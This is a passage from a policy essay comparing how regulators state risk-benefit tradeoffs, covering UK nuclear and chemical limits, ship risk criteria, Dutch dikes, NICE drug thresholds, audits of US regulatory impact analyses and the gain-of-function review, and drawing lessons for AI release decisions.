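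The 1992 revision also made that weighing harder. In 1988, HSE had suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992, it decided that it could not specify a maximum number of reactors, partly because that number depended on "whatever benefit society chooses to assign to nuclear power", and it preferred to limit the risk at each plant. A limit per plant allows the total risk to grow with the number of plants, and Parliament needs the total to judge whether nuclear power is worthwhile.

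HSE gives more of its reasoning in its advice on new housing. It advises planners to refuse most housing near a hazardous chemical plant if residents would face a risk of death above 1 in 100,000 per year, a limit ten times stricter than the upper limit for people exposed to existing industry. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little compared with making existing developments safer. Readers can therefore see why the two limits differ, and a council that badly needs houses can challenge the claim that refusal costs little.

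Publication has let critics challenge HSE's numbers, and Barnes changed one of them. Thomas (2019) wrote that the method behind Britain's official value of preventing a death had "lost credibility" and argued for an alternative, the J-value, which divides the cost of a safety measure by the most it would be reasonable to spend on it. These disputes are about how much to spend on safety, and they don't show what Britain gains from the activities that create the risks.

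### Limits borrowed from other limits

Koessler and colleagues identified three approaches to setting risk limits in a non-systematic review of several industries. HSE looks at risks that people already run, most regulators seem to have copied existing limits, and few have attempted cost-benefit analysis.

A comparison can be informative if both activities provide the same benefit. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. If burning coal is worth its dangers, and nuclear power provides the same electricity at the same price with fewer deaths, nuclear power is worth its dangers too. Nobody has to calculate the value of electricity to reach that conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues describe a European transport rule that relies on similar reasoning, under which a new system may add no more risk than the best existing ones.

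This works only if someone has already shown that the older technology is worthwhile and the new one does roughly the same job. Koessler and colleagues suspect that no other industry's benefits are similar enough to AI's, and that regulators might therefore have to do the cost-benefit analysis after all.

Copying also hasn't produced a common standard. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) compared the limits used for aircraft, roads, railways, nuclear plants, chemical works, oil platforms and healthcare. British regulators used similar approaches across industries, and some other countries had adopted them, but overall the criteria differed more than they agreed.

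### How ships got their limits from aircraft

The main exception Koessler and colleagues give is shipping, where analysts derived a risk limit from a measure of benefit. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates ships, uses a procedure called formal safety assessment to compare the risks and costs of proposed rules. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) traces the procedure to a British submission in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002. The consultancy DNV calculated risk limits for passenger ships in 1999, and Norway submitted them to the IMO in 2000.

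Spouge and Skjong set out the derivation for a typical Norwegian ferry that carries passengers and vehicles:

1. Between 1990 and 1994, aircraft accidents killed 5.1 people for every $1 billion that airlines earned from passengers. DNV chose aviation as the benchmark because of its high safety standards and open reporting.
2. Seven Norwegian ferries, with an average of 1,700 passengers, each earned about $14 million a year from tickets. At aviation's ratio, such a ferry could cause about 0.07 deaths a year, or one every 14 years.
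3. DNV spread these deaths over accidents of different sizes, and required an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. After rounding, this allowed a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident with at least one death, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one with at least 100.
4. DNV then called a risk intolerable if it was more than ten times this benchmark, and negligible if it was less than a tenth of it. An accident that kills 100 or more people is therefore intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 1,000, and negligible if it is below 1 in 100,000.

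This method comes closer than HSE's to showing the benefit gained from the risk. Aviation's ratio corresponds to $196 million of revenue for each expected death. But the last step widens that figure by a factor of ten in each direction, to between about $20 million and $2 billion, and Spouge and Skjong don't derive that factor from the benefits of shipping.

The ratio of 5.1 deaths per $1 billion of flights comes from aviation's accident record and earnings, not from a judgement about how much benefit justifies a death. Maritime regulators had a separate figure for the value of preventing a death, $3 million, which they used to decide whether safety measures were worth their cost. If the $14 million in ticket revenue were the ferry's whole benefit, the break-even formula would allow nearly five deaths a year at that value. That is about 65 times as many as the aviation benchmark allows, because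 aviation has a good safety record.

Revenue can also rank ships wrongly, because it leaves out any value a journey has beyond the fare. A subsidised ferry that connects an island to its only hospital may earn much less than a cruise ship with the same number of passengers. If analysts applied the ratio to each ship's own revenue, the formula would allow more deaths on the cruise ship. If fares doubled across the industry and nothing else changed, it would allow twice as many deaths.

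Spouge and Skjong repeated the calculation with figures for 2012. Airlines had become safer and were earning much more, so aviation's ratio had fallen to 0.73 deaths per $1 billion, a seventh of the earlier figure. But the limit per passenger hardly changed. Spouge and Skjong attribute this to lower ferry revenue per passenger, although in their own figures this revenue rose from $8,200 to $50,000 a year. The formula allows more deaths when revenue is higher, so the rise almost cancelled the fall in aviation's ratio.

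Readers can find that slip because the derivation gives every input. They can also object to the choice of year, since airline deaths were much lower in 2013 and much higher in 2014, or ask why ferries should get any credit for charging more. They could have done none of this with only a limit of 1 in 1,000. The derivation was less open at first because DNV's 1999 study was confidential, but *Societal risk and societal benefits* (Skjong and Eknes, 2002) later outlined the approach in a journal.

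It's less clear how much the calculation influenced the limit. DNV also did a version for crew, based on deaths at work and national income in Norway and the United States. The result was 7.3 in 1,000 per year for an accident with at least one death, which DNV rounded to 1 in 100. The rounded figure produced the same limits its consultants had already recommended in 1996.

In the updated version, Spouge and Skjong suggest basing the limit on the number of passengers a ship carries, which is easier to find out than its revenue. This would avoid the odd result for the island ferry, but an official applying the limit would no longer see any measure of benefit.

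### What the Dutch save by accepting floods

In 1953, a storm broke through sea dikes in the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The mathematician David van Dantzig, who advised the committee planning new defences, published a method in 1956 for deciding how high a dike should be. A higher dike costs more but makes a flood less likely, so he looked for the height that minimised the cost of the dike plus the expected future damage.

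Let k be the cost of raising a dike by one metre, V the damage a flood would do, and r the yearly discount rate, which makes future damage count for less than present damage. Each extra bit of height cuts the chance of a flood by a fixed proportion, and the constant a measures how steeply it falls. In a simplified version of van Dantzig's model, the best yearly chance of a flood is

p = (k × r) / (a × V).

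Suppose raising a dike by a metre costs €100 million and cuts the yearly chance of a flood to about a twentieth of what it was (a = 3), a flood would do €20 billion of damage, and the discount rate is 2%. The best yearly chance of a flood is then 1 in 30,000. The last ten centimetres needed to reach it cost €10 million and prevent damage worth about €11.7 million today. Another ten would also cost €10 million but prevent only about €8.6 million of damage, so the builders should stop there.

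The formula shows that the country accepts the remaining risk to save money on higher dikes. It also shows which assumptions matter. If the area behind the dike becomes twice as valuable, the acceptable chance of a flood halves. If officials raise the discount rate from 2% to 4%, the acceptable chance doubles, even though the sea and the houses are the same. A resident who sees the calculation can challenge the choice of discount rate.

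The current Dutch flood standards, which took effect in 2017, also draw on published cost-benefit calculations. These counted each death as a loss of €6.7 million, plus property damage. The law sets a separate standard for each stretch of the main defences, mostly at a yearly flood chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000.

Cost-benefit analysis alone would have given strong protection to cities and much less to thinly populated land, where a flood destroys less. The government therefore added a minimum standard that, by 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, its dikes must keep the yearly chance of a flood below 1 in 1,000, even if that costs more than the expected damage. Where the minimum and the economic calculation differ, the stricter one generally applies.

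The Dutch calculations are unusually complete because dikes are a safety measure, and the costs and benefits of safety measures are easier to price. The calculations assume that people should live on low-lying land. An AI developer could use the same method to work out how much to spend on safeguards, but it would still have to decide whether the model was worth releasing.

### A published price and the patients who pay it

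The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments England's National Health Service (NHS) should fund. It publishes a price for a benefit, the quality-adjusted life year, instead of a limit on a risk. One quality-adjusted life year equals one year in full health, or two years in a state that the public rates as half as good in surveys. If a drug costs £10,000 more than existing care and adds 0.4 quality-adjusted life years, the extra cost is £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

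For about two decades, NICE normally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per extra year of healthy life. In December 2025, the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026, as part of an agreement with the United States on medicines.

The NHS has a limited budget, so money spent on a new drug can't be spent on other care. In 2015, Claxton and colleagues at the University of York compared spending and death rates across local parts of the NHS and estimated that existing care produced an extra healthy year for about £13,000. If that is right, a drug that costs £30,000 per healthy year takes about 2.3 healthy years from other patients for each one it provides. Those patients might wait longer for an operation or never get a mental health appointment, and they rarely learn that a drug approval was the reason.

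The estimate is open to dispute because Claxton and colleagues had good data on deaths but had to infer much of the effect on quality of life. Later work nevertheless reached a similar conclusion. In the *Lancet* in 2024, Naci and colleagues estimated that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 had produced 3.75 million healthy years at a cost of £75 billion. At £15,000 per healthy year, spending the same money on existing NHS services would have produced about 5 million.

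This criticism was possible because NICE publishes its price. If NICE had approved drugs case by case as "good value", Claxton and colleagues could still have calculated what existing care achieves, but they would have had no official figure to compare it with. The government then raised the price, moving it further from their estimate. Its other aims included better access to new drugs and investment by drug companies. Publishing the number made a hidden loss visible, but it didn't give the patients who bear that loss a way to stop the increase.

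### Patients who chose the risk themselves

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis. American regulators approved it in November 2004. Its makers withdrew it three months later, after patients in trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. At a public hearing in 2006, patients asked regulators to allow the drug again, and it returned that year under a programme that restricted its use and monitored everyone who took it.

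By then, regulators had estimates of both the benefit and the risk. In the main trial, natalizumab had reduced relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo and slowed the progress of disability. In a review of patients from the trials, the estimated risk of PML was about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. The regulators did not publish a maximum tolerable risk alongside this estimate. They judged that the drug should be available and left each patient to decide with a doctor whether to take it.

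In a study published in 2009, Johnson and colleagues then asked 651 people with multiple sclerosis to choose between pairs of hypothetical treatments with different benefits and risks. They used these choices to calculate the largest risk patients would accept for a given benefit. For a treatment that cut relapses over five years from four to one and extended the time before disability worsened from three years to five, patients would on average accept a 0.38% (about 1 in 260) yearly risk of death or severe disability from PML. This is more than five times the risk estimated from the trials.

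Of the five cases, this one most directly states the benefit gained in return for a risk. The study describes that benefit in terms patients understand, without converting it into money. It also avoids the main weakness of inferring preferences from accident statistics, because the researchers controlled which options people had and what they knew about them. But the choices were hypothetical, and the average doesn't show that some patients would accept far more risk and others none.

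The patients were also choosing for themselves. Anyone who found the risk too great could refuse the drug, and those who took it got the benefits and bore the risk. Later research let patients consider their individual risk. A blood test for the virus that causes PML, together with a patient's treatment history, could separate people with a risk below 1 in 10,000 from people with a risk of about 1 in 90. A survey of an AI model's users could similarly measure how much risk they would accept for its benefits, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill might never have used the model, and they could not opt out of the risk.

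## What has four decades of required cost-benefit analysis made visible?

HSE, the Dutch government and NICE largely chose how much of their reasoning to publish. American agencies have had less choice since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for every major regulation. Presidents of both parties have kept the requirement, and agencies have written hundreds of these analyses. This is probably the longest test by any government of whether requiring agencies to state tradeoffs makes those tradeoffs visible.

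### What agencies have to state

Reagan's Executive Order 12291 barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh the potential costs" (Reagan Library text). It also required them to choose objectives that maximised net benefits and to meet each objective at the least cost to society.

President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (Hahn and Dudley, 2007) notes that Clinton's order requires benefits to "justify" costs rather than outweigh them, and puts more emphasis on openness and on who gains and who loses. "Justify" gives officials more room for judgement, so they might, for example, favour a rule that helps poor people at a somewhat greater cost to everyone else. Both orders let agencies describe some effects only in words.

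Agencies do the fullest analysis for "economically significant" rules, mainly those with an effect of at least $100 million a year. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews these rules before agencies issue them. OMB's 2003 guide to the analysis, Circular A-4, covers matters such as which baseline to use, which alternatives to compare and how to discount future effects.

The discount rate can decide the result of an analysis when benefits arrive late. A benefit of $1 billion in 50 years is worth $34 million today at a rate of 7%, $228 million at 3% and $372 million at 2%. The 2003 circular told agencies to use both 7% and 3%. In November 2023, the Biden administration dropped the 7% rate and lowered the 3% rate to 2%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*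 says the revision also gave agencies guidance on comparing effects on different groups and on when to count effects abroad.

According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Within 15 months, the government had raised the value it put on the distant future and lowered it again. Anyone could see both changes because the circular states the discount rate. An AI developer that says its benefits exceed its risks makes a similar choice about the future without stating a rate.

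### A budget that counts one side

President Trump added a different kind of requirement in January 2025. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to issue ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one and to keep the total cost of new rules within an allowance, which was well below zero for the 2025 fiscal year. OMB's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports that agencies took 129 deregulatory actions for each regulatory one and saved about $211.8 billion in present and future regulatory costs. By mid-2026, the total was $1.2 trillion, according to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026).

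These totals leave out what people lose when a rule is repealed. The hypothetical brake rule described earlier cost carmakers $300 million a year and prevented deaths valued at $400 million a year. If the government repealed it, the repeal would count as a saving of $300 million a year under the allowance, although the country would be $100 million a year worse off. Agencies are still supposed to estimate benefits under the reinstated circular, so the $400 million might appear in the analysis of the repeal, but it wouldn't affect whether the agency had met its target.

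The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) estimates that repealing Biden-era rules would add 0.29 percentage points a year to economic growth for 20 years. A footnote discloses that this estimate assumes, among other simplifications, that the rules produce no market benefits, an assumption "surely violated in practice". A reader who saw only the growth figure would not know that it leaves out those benefits.

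The annual report on the total costs and benefits of federal rules, which Congress requires from OMB, has also lapsed. The latest final report on OMB's *Reports* page covers the 2023 fiscal year and is dated 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, noted in *Goodbye to the roaring twenties of regulation* (2025) that not even a draft for 2024 had appeared. In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Crews (2026) was still asking for the report's return because it would give a fuller picture of Trump's own actions.

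### What auditors found in the analyses

Several groups of researchers have checked whether agencies supply the analysis the orders require. In *Assessing regulatory impact analyses*, Hahn and colleagues (2000) turned Clinton's order and OMB's guidelines into a checklist. They applied it to 48 major environmental, health and safety rules from April 1996 to July 1999, and a second researcher checked each result. Agencies calculated net benefits for only 29% of the rules. They discussed no alternatives for 27% and provided no executive summary for 44%, though the analyses can run to hundreds of pages.

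Hahn and Dudley applied a similar checklist to 74 analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote between 1982 and 1999, under Reagan, the first President Bush and Clinton. The EPA estimated at least some costs in dollars in every analysis, but it estimated any benefits in dollars in only about half. It gave no figure for net benefits in 69% of the analyses.

Some of the gaps are hard to explain by missing evidence. Of the 39 analyses with dollar figures for some costs and some benefits, 16 did not subtract the costs from the benefits. In two analyses, the EPA estimated how many lives a rule would save but put no dollar value on any benefit, although it only had to multiply the lives saved by the value of a statistical life. Hahn and Dudley say the extra expense would have been trivial.

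The EPA also estimated the dollar cost of alternatives less often, doing so for at least one alternative in 78% of its analyses under Reagan and 43% under Clinton. Readers of the other analyses could learn what the chosen rule cost, but not whether a stricter or looser version would have been better value. The overall quality of the analyses hardly changed. The average analysis included 30.0 of the 76 checklist items before the end of 1990 and 30.5 afterwards.

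A checklist records only whether a figure is present. One of the high-scoring analyses, of the EPA's limits on ozone, left out ozone's role in blocking harmful ultraviolet light, and critics have attacked it sharply for that and for its cost estimates. Analyses of some rules, such as those that make companies disclose information, would score badly however hard officials tried, because the benefits are so difficult to measure.

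Researchers at the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University tried to judge quality more directly. Two trained readers scored each analysis from 0 to 5 on several questions, such as how good its evidence was and whether the agency explained how it had used the results. In *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (2013), Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall compared analyses of rules proposed in 2008, 2009 and 2010. They found that quality was generally low but varied widely, and that it differed little between the Bush and Obama administrations. In The Regulatory Review's *Trickle-down Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2012), they concluded that changing the institutions would improve quality more than changing the people in charge.

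*Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) extended the scoring to all 130 economically significant rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 to require or ban something. The analyses averaged 10.7 out of 20 for quality. Agencies gave dollar figures for both the costs and the benefits of 82 rules (63%). But only 29 analyses contained reasonably thorough evidence that the rule would produce the outcome the agency wanted, which left many of the benefit figures with weak support.

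| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | 48 major rules, 1996–1999 | Net benefits stated for 29% |
| Hahn and Dudley | 74 EPA analyses, 1982–1999 | Some costs and some benefits in dollars in 53%; net benefits stated in 31% |
| Ellig | 130 proposed rules, 2008–2013 | Both sides in dollars for 63% |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend. The 130 rules made up less than 1% of the 14,795 that agencies proposed in those six years, and most of the others were too small to need a full analysis.

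OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025), the latest official count, lists 58 major rules from executive agencies in the 2023 fiscal year. Agencies put both benefits and costs in dollars for 19 of them (about a third), only costs for ten, and only benefits for one. Many of the other 28 moved money between groups, as Medicare rules do, and agencies often don't analyse such rules in the same way. Of the 30 rules with a dollar figure for benefits or costs, 19 (63%) had both.

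For fiscal years 2020 to 2022, OMB (2024) found figures for both benefits and costs for only 31 of more than 200 rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025) shows an improvement from nine such rules in 2020 to 19 in 2023, although the total number of major rules fell.

The 19 rules had estimated benefits of $49 billion to $78 billion a year and costs of $15 billion to $19 billion. OMB warns that such totals may be neither precise nor complete, partly because agencies use different baselines and assumptions. The comparison also excludes the ten rules with costs but no dollar figure for benefits. (What happens to a benefit that has no number is the subject of the next section.)

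Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, cite a study by Renda of 70 impact assessments that the European Commission had completed by June 2005. The Commission gave a best estimate of total costs in 19% of them, compared with 65% in the EPA sample. Only about one in eight analyses in each group gave a best estimate of net benefits.

### When the analysis changed the rule

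The best-known success concerns leaded petrol. When Reagan took office, his administration planned to scrap a rule that required refiners to remove lead faster. Christopher DeMuth, the OMB official who reviewed it, later recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that lead was much more harmful than they had thought, and the administration made the rule stricter instead.

Hahn and Tetlock list the main figures for the rule cutting lead in gasoline, in 1983 dollars. Lower blood pressure in adults would avoid more than $18 billion in medical costs, lost wages and deaths. Medical treatment and remedial education for children would cost almost $2 billion less, drivers would save about $3 billion on maintenance, and cleaner exhaust was worth about $600 million. Refiners would pay less than $2 billion. Without the blood-pressure estimate, the benefits still came to about $5.6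 billion, so someone who distrusted the largest number could still support the rule. The analysis also showed that letting refiners save credits for early reductions would cut costs by $200 million.

In this case the tradeoff became visible and the decision changed, but conditions were favorable. The benefits were large and measurable, the costs fell on an industry that economists could model in detail, and officials did the analysis before settling on a rule.

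Smaller improvements seem to be common. In a collection that the economist Richard Morgenstern published in 1997, economists described 12 environmental rules they had worked on and reported that analysis had reduced costs in all 12 cases and increased benefits in five. They were judging their own work, but their agreement is still some evidence that analysis helped. Some added that it had seldom changed how officials saw the problem. For example, it helped the agency decide how strict a rule should be, but often not whether an entirely different approach would work better.

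Hahn and Tetlock also report that early drafts of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments would have required some controls on toxic emissions that were infeasible or cost far more than they were worth. One of them had worked closely on the White House version and saw economic analysis help soften these requirements.

But Hahn and Tetlock found no good evidence of a large effect across all rules. They cite Farrow's study of 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rules that reviewers rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones they approved, though the difference should have been large if reviewers had been using cost-effectiveness to choose between rules. The final versions of rules were also no more cost-effective than the proposals.

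Agencies also adopted rules whose costs exceeded their benefits by the agencies' own estimates. Hahn and Tetlock examined 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 that had substantial benefits and costs in dollars, and calculated that 14 probably cost more than they were worth, by a total of about $2.8 billion a year. Benefits not given a dollar value may have justified some of them. Hahn and Litan had earlier used the published numbers to identify about ten such rules in *An Analysis of the Third Government Report on the Benefits and Costs*, and asked OMB either to propose changing them or to explain why they should stay. OMB was not required to answer.

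Hahn and Tetlock nevertheless support more analysis, partly because officials may drop a bad rule before proposing it if they know the analysis will make it look terrible. Studies that compare proposed rules with final ones can't detect this effect, which Hahn and Tetlock think could be the most important one. A typical analysis also cost only about $700,000 in the 1990s, while the rules often cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

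Published cost-benefit estimates occasionally reach a wider public too. According to Hahn and Malik (2004), OMB's sixth yearly report made the front page of the *Washington Post* because it found that the benefits of clean air rules were five to seven times their costs. Hahn and Malik describe such coverage as unusual, but the report gave supporters of the rules a number to quote.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

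A stated benefit can also be wrong. In 2005, OMB compared forecasts with later results for 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated benefits much more often than they underestimated them. For a 1987 rule on workers' exposure to formaldehyde, the government overestimated benefits at least tenfold and costs twofold. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, it got the benefits right but overestimated costs twentyfold. The 47 rules were not a random sample, and adding or removing a few can reverse the overall result. *Retrospective analysis of U.S. federal environmental regulation*, which also relies on case studies, found only a slight tendency to overestimate both benefits and costs.

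Agencies rarely make it easy to check their forecasts against results. Of the 108 rules that the Mercatus researchers scored on this point, only one came with a reasonably complete plan for measuring its results later. Without such a plan, an agency has little reason to fear that anybody will compare an optimistic forecast with what happened.

### Analysis after the decision

Many analyses seem to have had little influence because officials had already decided. Sally Katzen, who ran OMB's regulatory review office under Clinton, wrote in 2011 that agencies "too often" choose a rule first and then analyse it to comply with the requirement. Ellig also cites the law professor Wendy Wagner, who said critics see some sophisticated analyses as "litigation support documents". A former government economist recalled that senior managers had changed the cost and benefit estimates in one analysis. When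 OMB staff objected that the new estimates were poor, the White House told them to back off.

The scores fit these accounts. For 77 of the 130 rules, or 59%, the agency did not explain how any part of the analysis had affected its decisions, even though claiming some influence could have made it look more rational. Part of the reason may be legal, since opponents can challenge an analysis in court if the agency relies on it to justify a rule. Some agencies may therefore have used their analyses more than they said, hiding reasoning that the analyses were supposed to reveal.

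The rules a president cares about most can get weaker analysis than others. Ellig and Conover studied urgent rules that took effect before the public could comment, on homeland security under Bush and health care under Obama, and found that their analyses were significantly less thorough than those for other major rules. OMB's reviewers can normally send a poor analysis back, but if the White House has already promised the rule, they know an appeal to the president would fail. Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall found a similar pattern in ordinary rules, where agencies that shared an administration's politics tended to produce worse analyses than other agencies.

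An analysis can also become uninformative when it is routine. Six of the 130 rules set the yearly limits on hunting migratory birds, and the Interior Department submitted the same analysis for each one.

Even a poor analysis can help critics if the agency publishes its assumptions. Without holding a hearing or floor debate on the idea, Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture in 2008 to inspect catfish processing plants. The department's risk assessment found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. Yet the department's analysis forecast that inspection would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because it assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do. Critics could find that assumption and ridicule it. The Senate voted to overturn the rule in May 2016, but the inspections continued.

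### The price of a year of life

The most influential comparison to come out of these numbers is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995). Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 life-saving measures, including vaccinations, seat belts and pollution controls, and adjusted them to make them comparable. For each measure, they calculated the net cost of saving one year of life.

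Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At these medians, $1 million saves about 53 years of life if spent on medical care and about four months if spent on controlling toxic substances.

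No single agency's analysis could have shown this, because an official judging a chemical rule compares the rule's costs with its benefits and may never ask what the money would achieve in a clinic. Tengs and Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones. Hahn and Litan cited the estimate as a reason for better analysis.

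John Morrall, an OMB economist, had published a similar table of federal rules in 1986. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling found that the government had never adopted many of the most expensive rules on the list, so there was no spending on them to move elsewhere. She also found that Morrall had replaced agencies' estimates of some risks with lower ones and had discounted future lives at 10% a year. Scholars, judges and politicians had repeated his figures as if they were the government's own. In 2002, Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman made a similar complaint about the estimate of 60,000 lives, since most of the environmental measures behind it had never taken effect.

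Discounting matters because many toxic substances cause cancer decades after exposure. Suppose a rule costs $5 million for each death it prevents 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 10%, each future death counts as about a seventeenth of a present one, so the table would show a cost of $87 million per life. At 3%, it would show $12 million. An equally expensive safety rule that prevents deaths this year would be listed at $5 million per life at any discount rate. The choice of discount rate alone can therefore make rules against cancer look much worse than rules against accidents.

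Morrall replied in 2003 with a new table limited to final rules. Hahn and Tetlock added three more recent ones, for a total of 79. The cost per life saved still ranged from $100,000, for a 1993 rule that made cigarette lighters harder for children to use, to more than $100 billion, for a 1991 rule on solid waste. The spread therefore can't be attributed to rules nobody adopted, as had been objected. Discounting can't explain the spread either. At a 10% rate, it would make one rule look a million times more expensive than another only if the lives were saved about 145 years later.

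Heinzerling's criticism still limits what the table can prove. Cost per life suits a rule whose main purpose is to prevent deaths, such as the one on lighters. Rules on waste also protect groundwater and land, so dividing their whole cost by the few deaths they prevent produces an enormous figure that is weak evidence of whether they are worthwhile. The gap between the least and most expensive rules is real, but the rules at the bottom of the table aren't necessarily mistakes.

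Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey then turned to history, and argued that cost-benefit tests would have blocked past environmental decisions that nearly everyone now approves of. One of their cases was the government's first steps against leaded petrol in the 1970s, when the evidence of harm was much weaker than by the time of the analysis that impressed DeMuth. Carlin, an EPA economist writing in a personal capacity, questioned in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) whether these cases supported their conclusion. The objection to cost-benefit tests is still serious for any new technology, because a test that counts only measured harms will favour whatever people have not yet studied.

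This argument was possible only because agencies had published numbers. Heinzerling could compare Morrall's figures with the agencies' own, and Morrall could rebuild the table to meet the objection. But nobody checked the original table thoroughly for 12 years, and by then many people had relied on it.

### What a similar duty would do for AI

If lawmakers required AI developers to state the costs and benefits of each major release, the American record suggests that developers would quantify whatever was easiest. Agencies usually quantified the cost of compliance. Developers would quantify revenue, the number of users and the price of safeguards, but not the chance of a catastrophe or most of what society gains from a model. An analysis could contain many numbers and still describe both sides of the main tradeoff only in words.

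The analysis would probably be weakest for the most important releases. OMB's reviewers report to the president and don't run the agencies they review, but even they give way when the White House wants a rule. Anthropic's chief executive helps approve the Risk Reports and also has a great deal to gain from a successful model.

Agencies face outside pressure that AI developers don't. In 2006, OMB reviewed 600 rules and accepted 69% of them only after changes, though some of the changes may have been minor. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, and courts can overturn it afterward. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome restrictions would fail. No official can send a developer's risk-benefit determination back for more work, and a user who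 finds it unconvincing generally can't ask a court to stop the release.

Despite all that pressure, agencies stated net benefits in fewer than a third of the analyses in the two older audits. A developer under a similar duty but without a reviewer would have even less reason to calculate them, particularly if someone might later use the figure in a lawsuit against it.

The wording of the duty would have some effect on what outsiders could audit. Hahn and colleagues could audit agencies because the orders and guidelines list what an analysis must contain, such as alternatives and net benefits. If a law asked developers only to explain why benefits justify risks, as Anthropic's policy does, outsiders would have little to check. A law could instead require figures for at least one safer option and one later release date, in a standard format, before the developer decides. Auditors could report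 how many developers had complied, even if they couldn't tell whether the figures were right.

Such a duty might also improve decisions in ways that outsiders never see, because a team that has to write down the case for a reckless release may abandon it. But this deterrent works only if the organisation does the analysis early and takes it seriously, whether or not it publishes the analysis.

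## What happens when the risk has a number and the benefit does not?

Virologists who make a virus more contagious and developers who release a powerful AI model ask the public to accept a similar tradeoff. Both hope to produce knowledge and medicine, but they risk a rare disaster that would mostly kill people who had no part in the work. The US government has spent more than a decade deciding whether to fund such virus experiments, known as gain-of-function research. During that time, it commissioned a long study that calculated the risks and described the benefits in words.

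### Ratios on one side, words on the other

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research, and Gryphon produced a draft of about a thousand pages in December 2015.

Casagrande (2016), who led Gryphon's study, explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* how Gryphon calculated the risk of a laboratory accident. Gryphon multiplied the chance that someone outside containment becomes infected, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a pandemic would do. It modelled each step separately and interviewed laboratory workers where records were insufficient.

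Most of the results were ratios. Work with the SARS virus, under its usual precautions, was about 3% as likely to cause a laboratory infection as work with seasonal influenza. An influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would be riskier than any known natural strain. Gryphon calculated that theft would be as dangerous as accidents if thieves covertly infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years.

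The break-even formula requires p, the yearly chance of disaster, and a ratio can't replace it. An experiment that makes a pandemic ten times more likely could raise the chance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Gryphon had too little data on accidents to estimate the starting chance with any confidence.

To assess the benefits, Gryphon collected the published arguments for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and asked whether safer methods could achieve the same results. It concluded that some experiments had no good substitute, such as those that help seasonal flu vaccine strains grow and those that adapt coronaviruses so that laboratory animals develop a disease like the human one. But it didn't estimate how likely these benefits were or how many people they would help.

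A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, reviewed the study. In its May 2016 draft report, the group wrote that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed project (NSABB, 2016). It would have welcomed an attempt to quantify the benefits, but acknowledged that Gryphon may have done the best it could with the available information.

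A rough estimate seems possible for at least one benefit. The working group noted that influenza kills up to 500,000 people a year. If the experiments improved vaccines enough to prevent one in 1,000 of those deaths, a rate invented for illustration, they would save up to 500 lives a year. Virologists could then have debated whether one in 1,000 was too high.

### What the critics could get hold of

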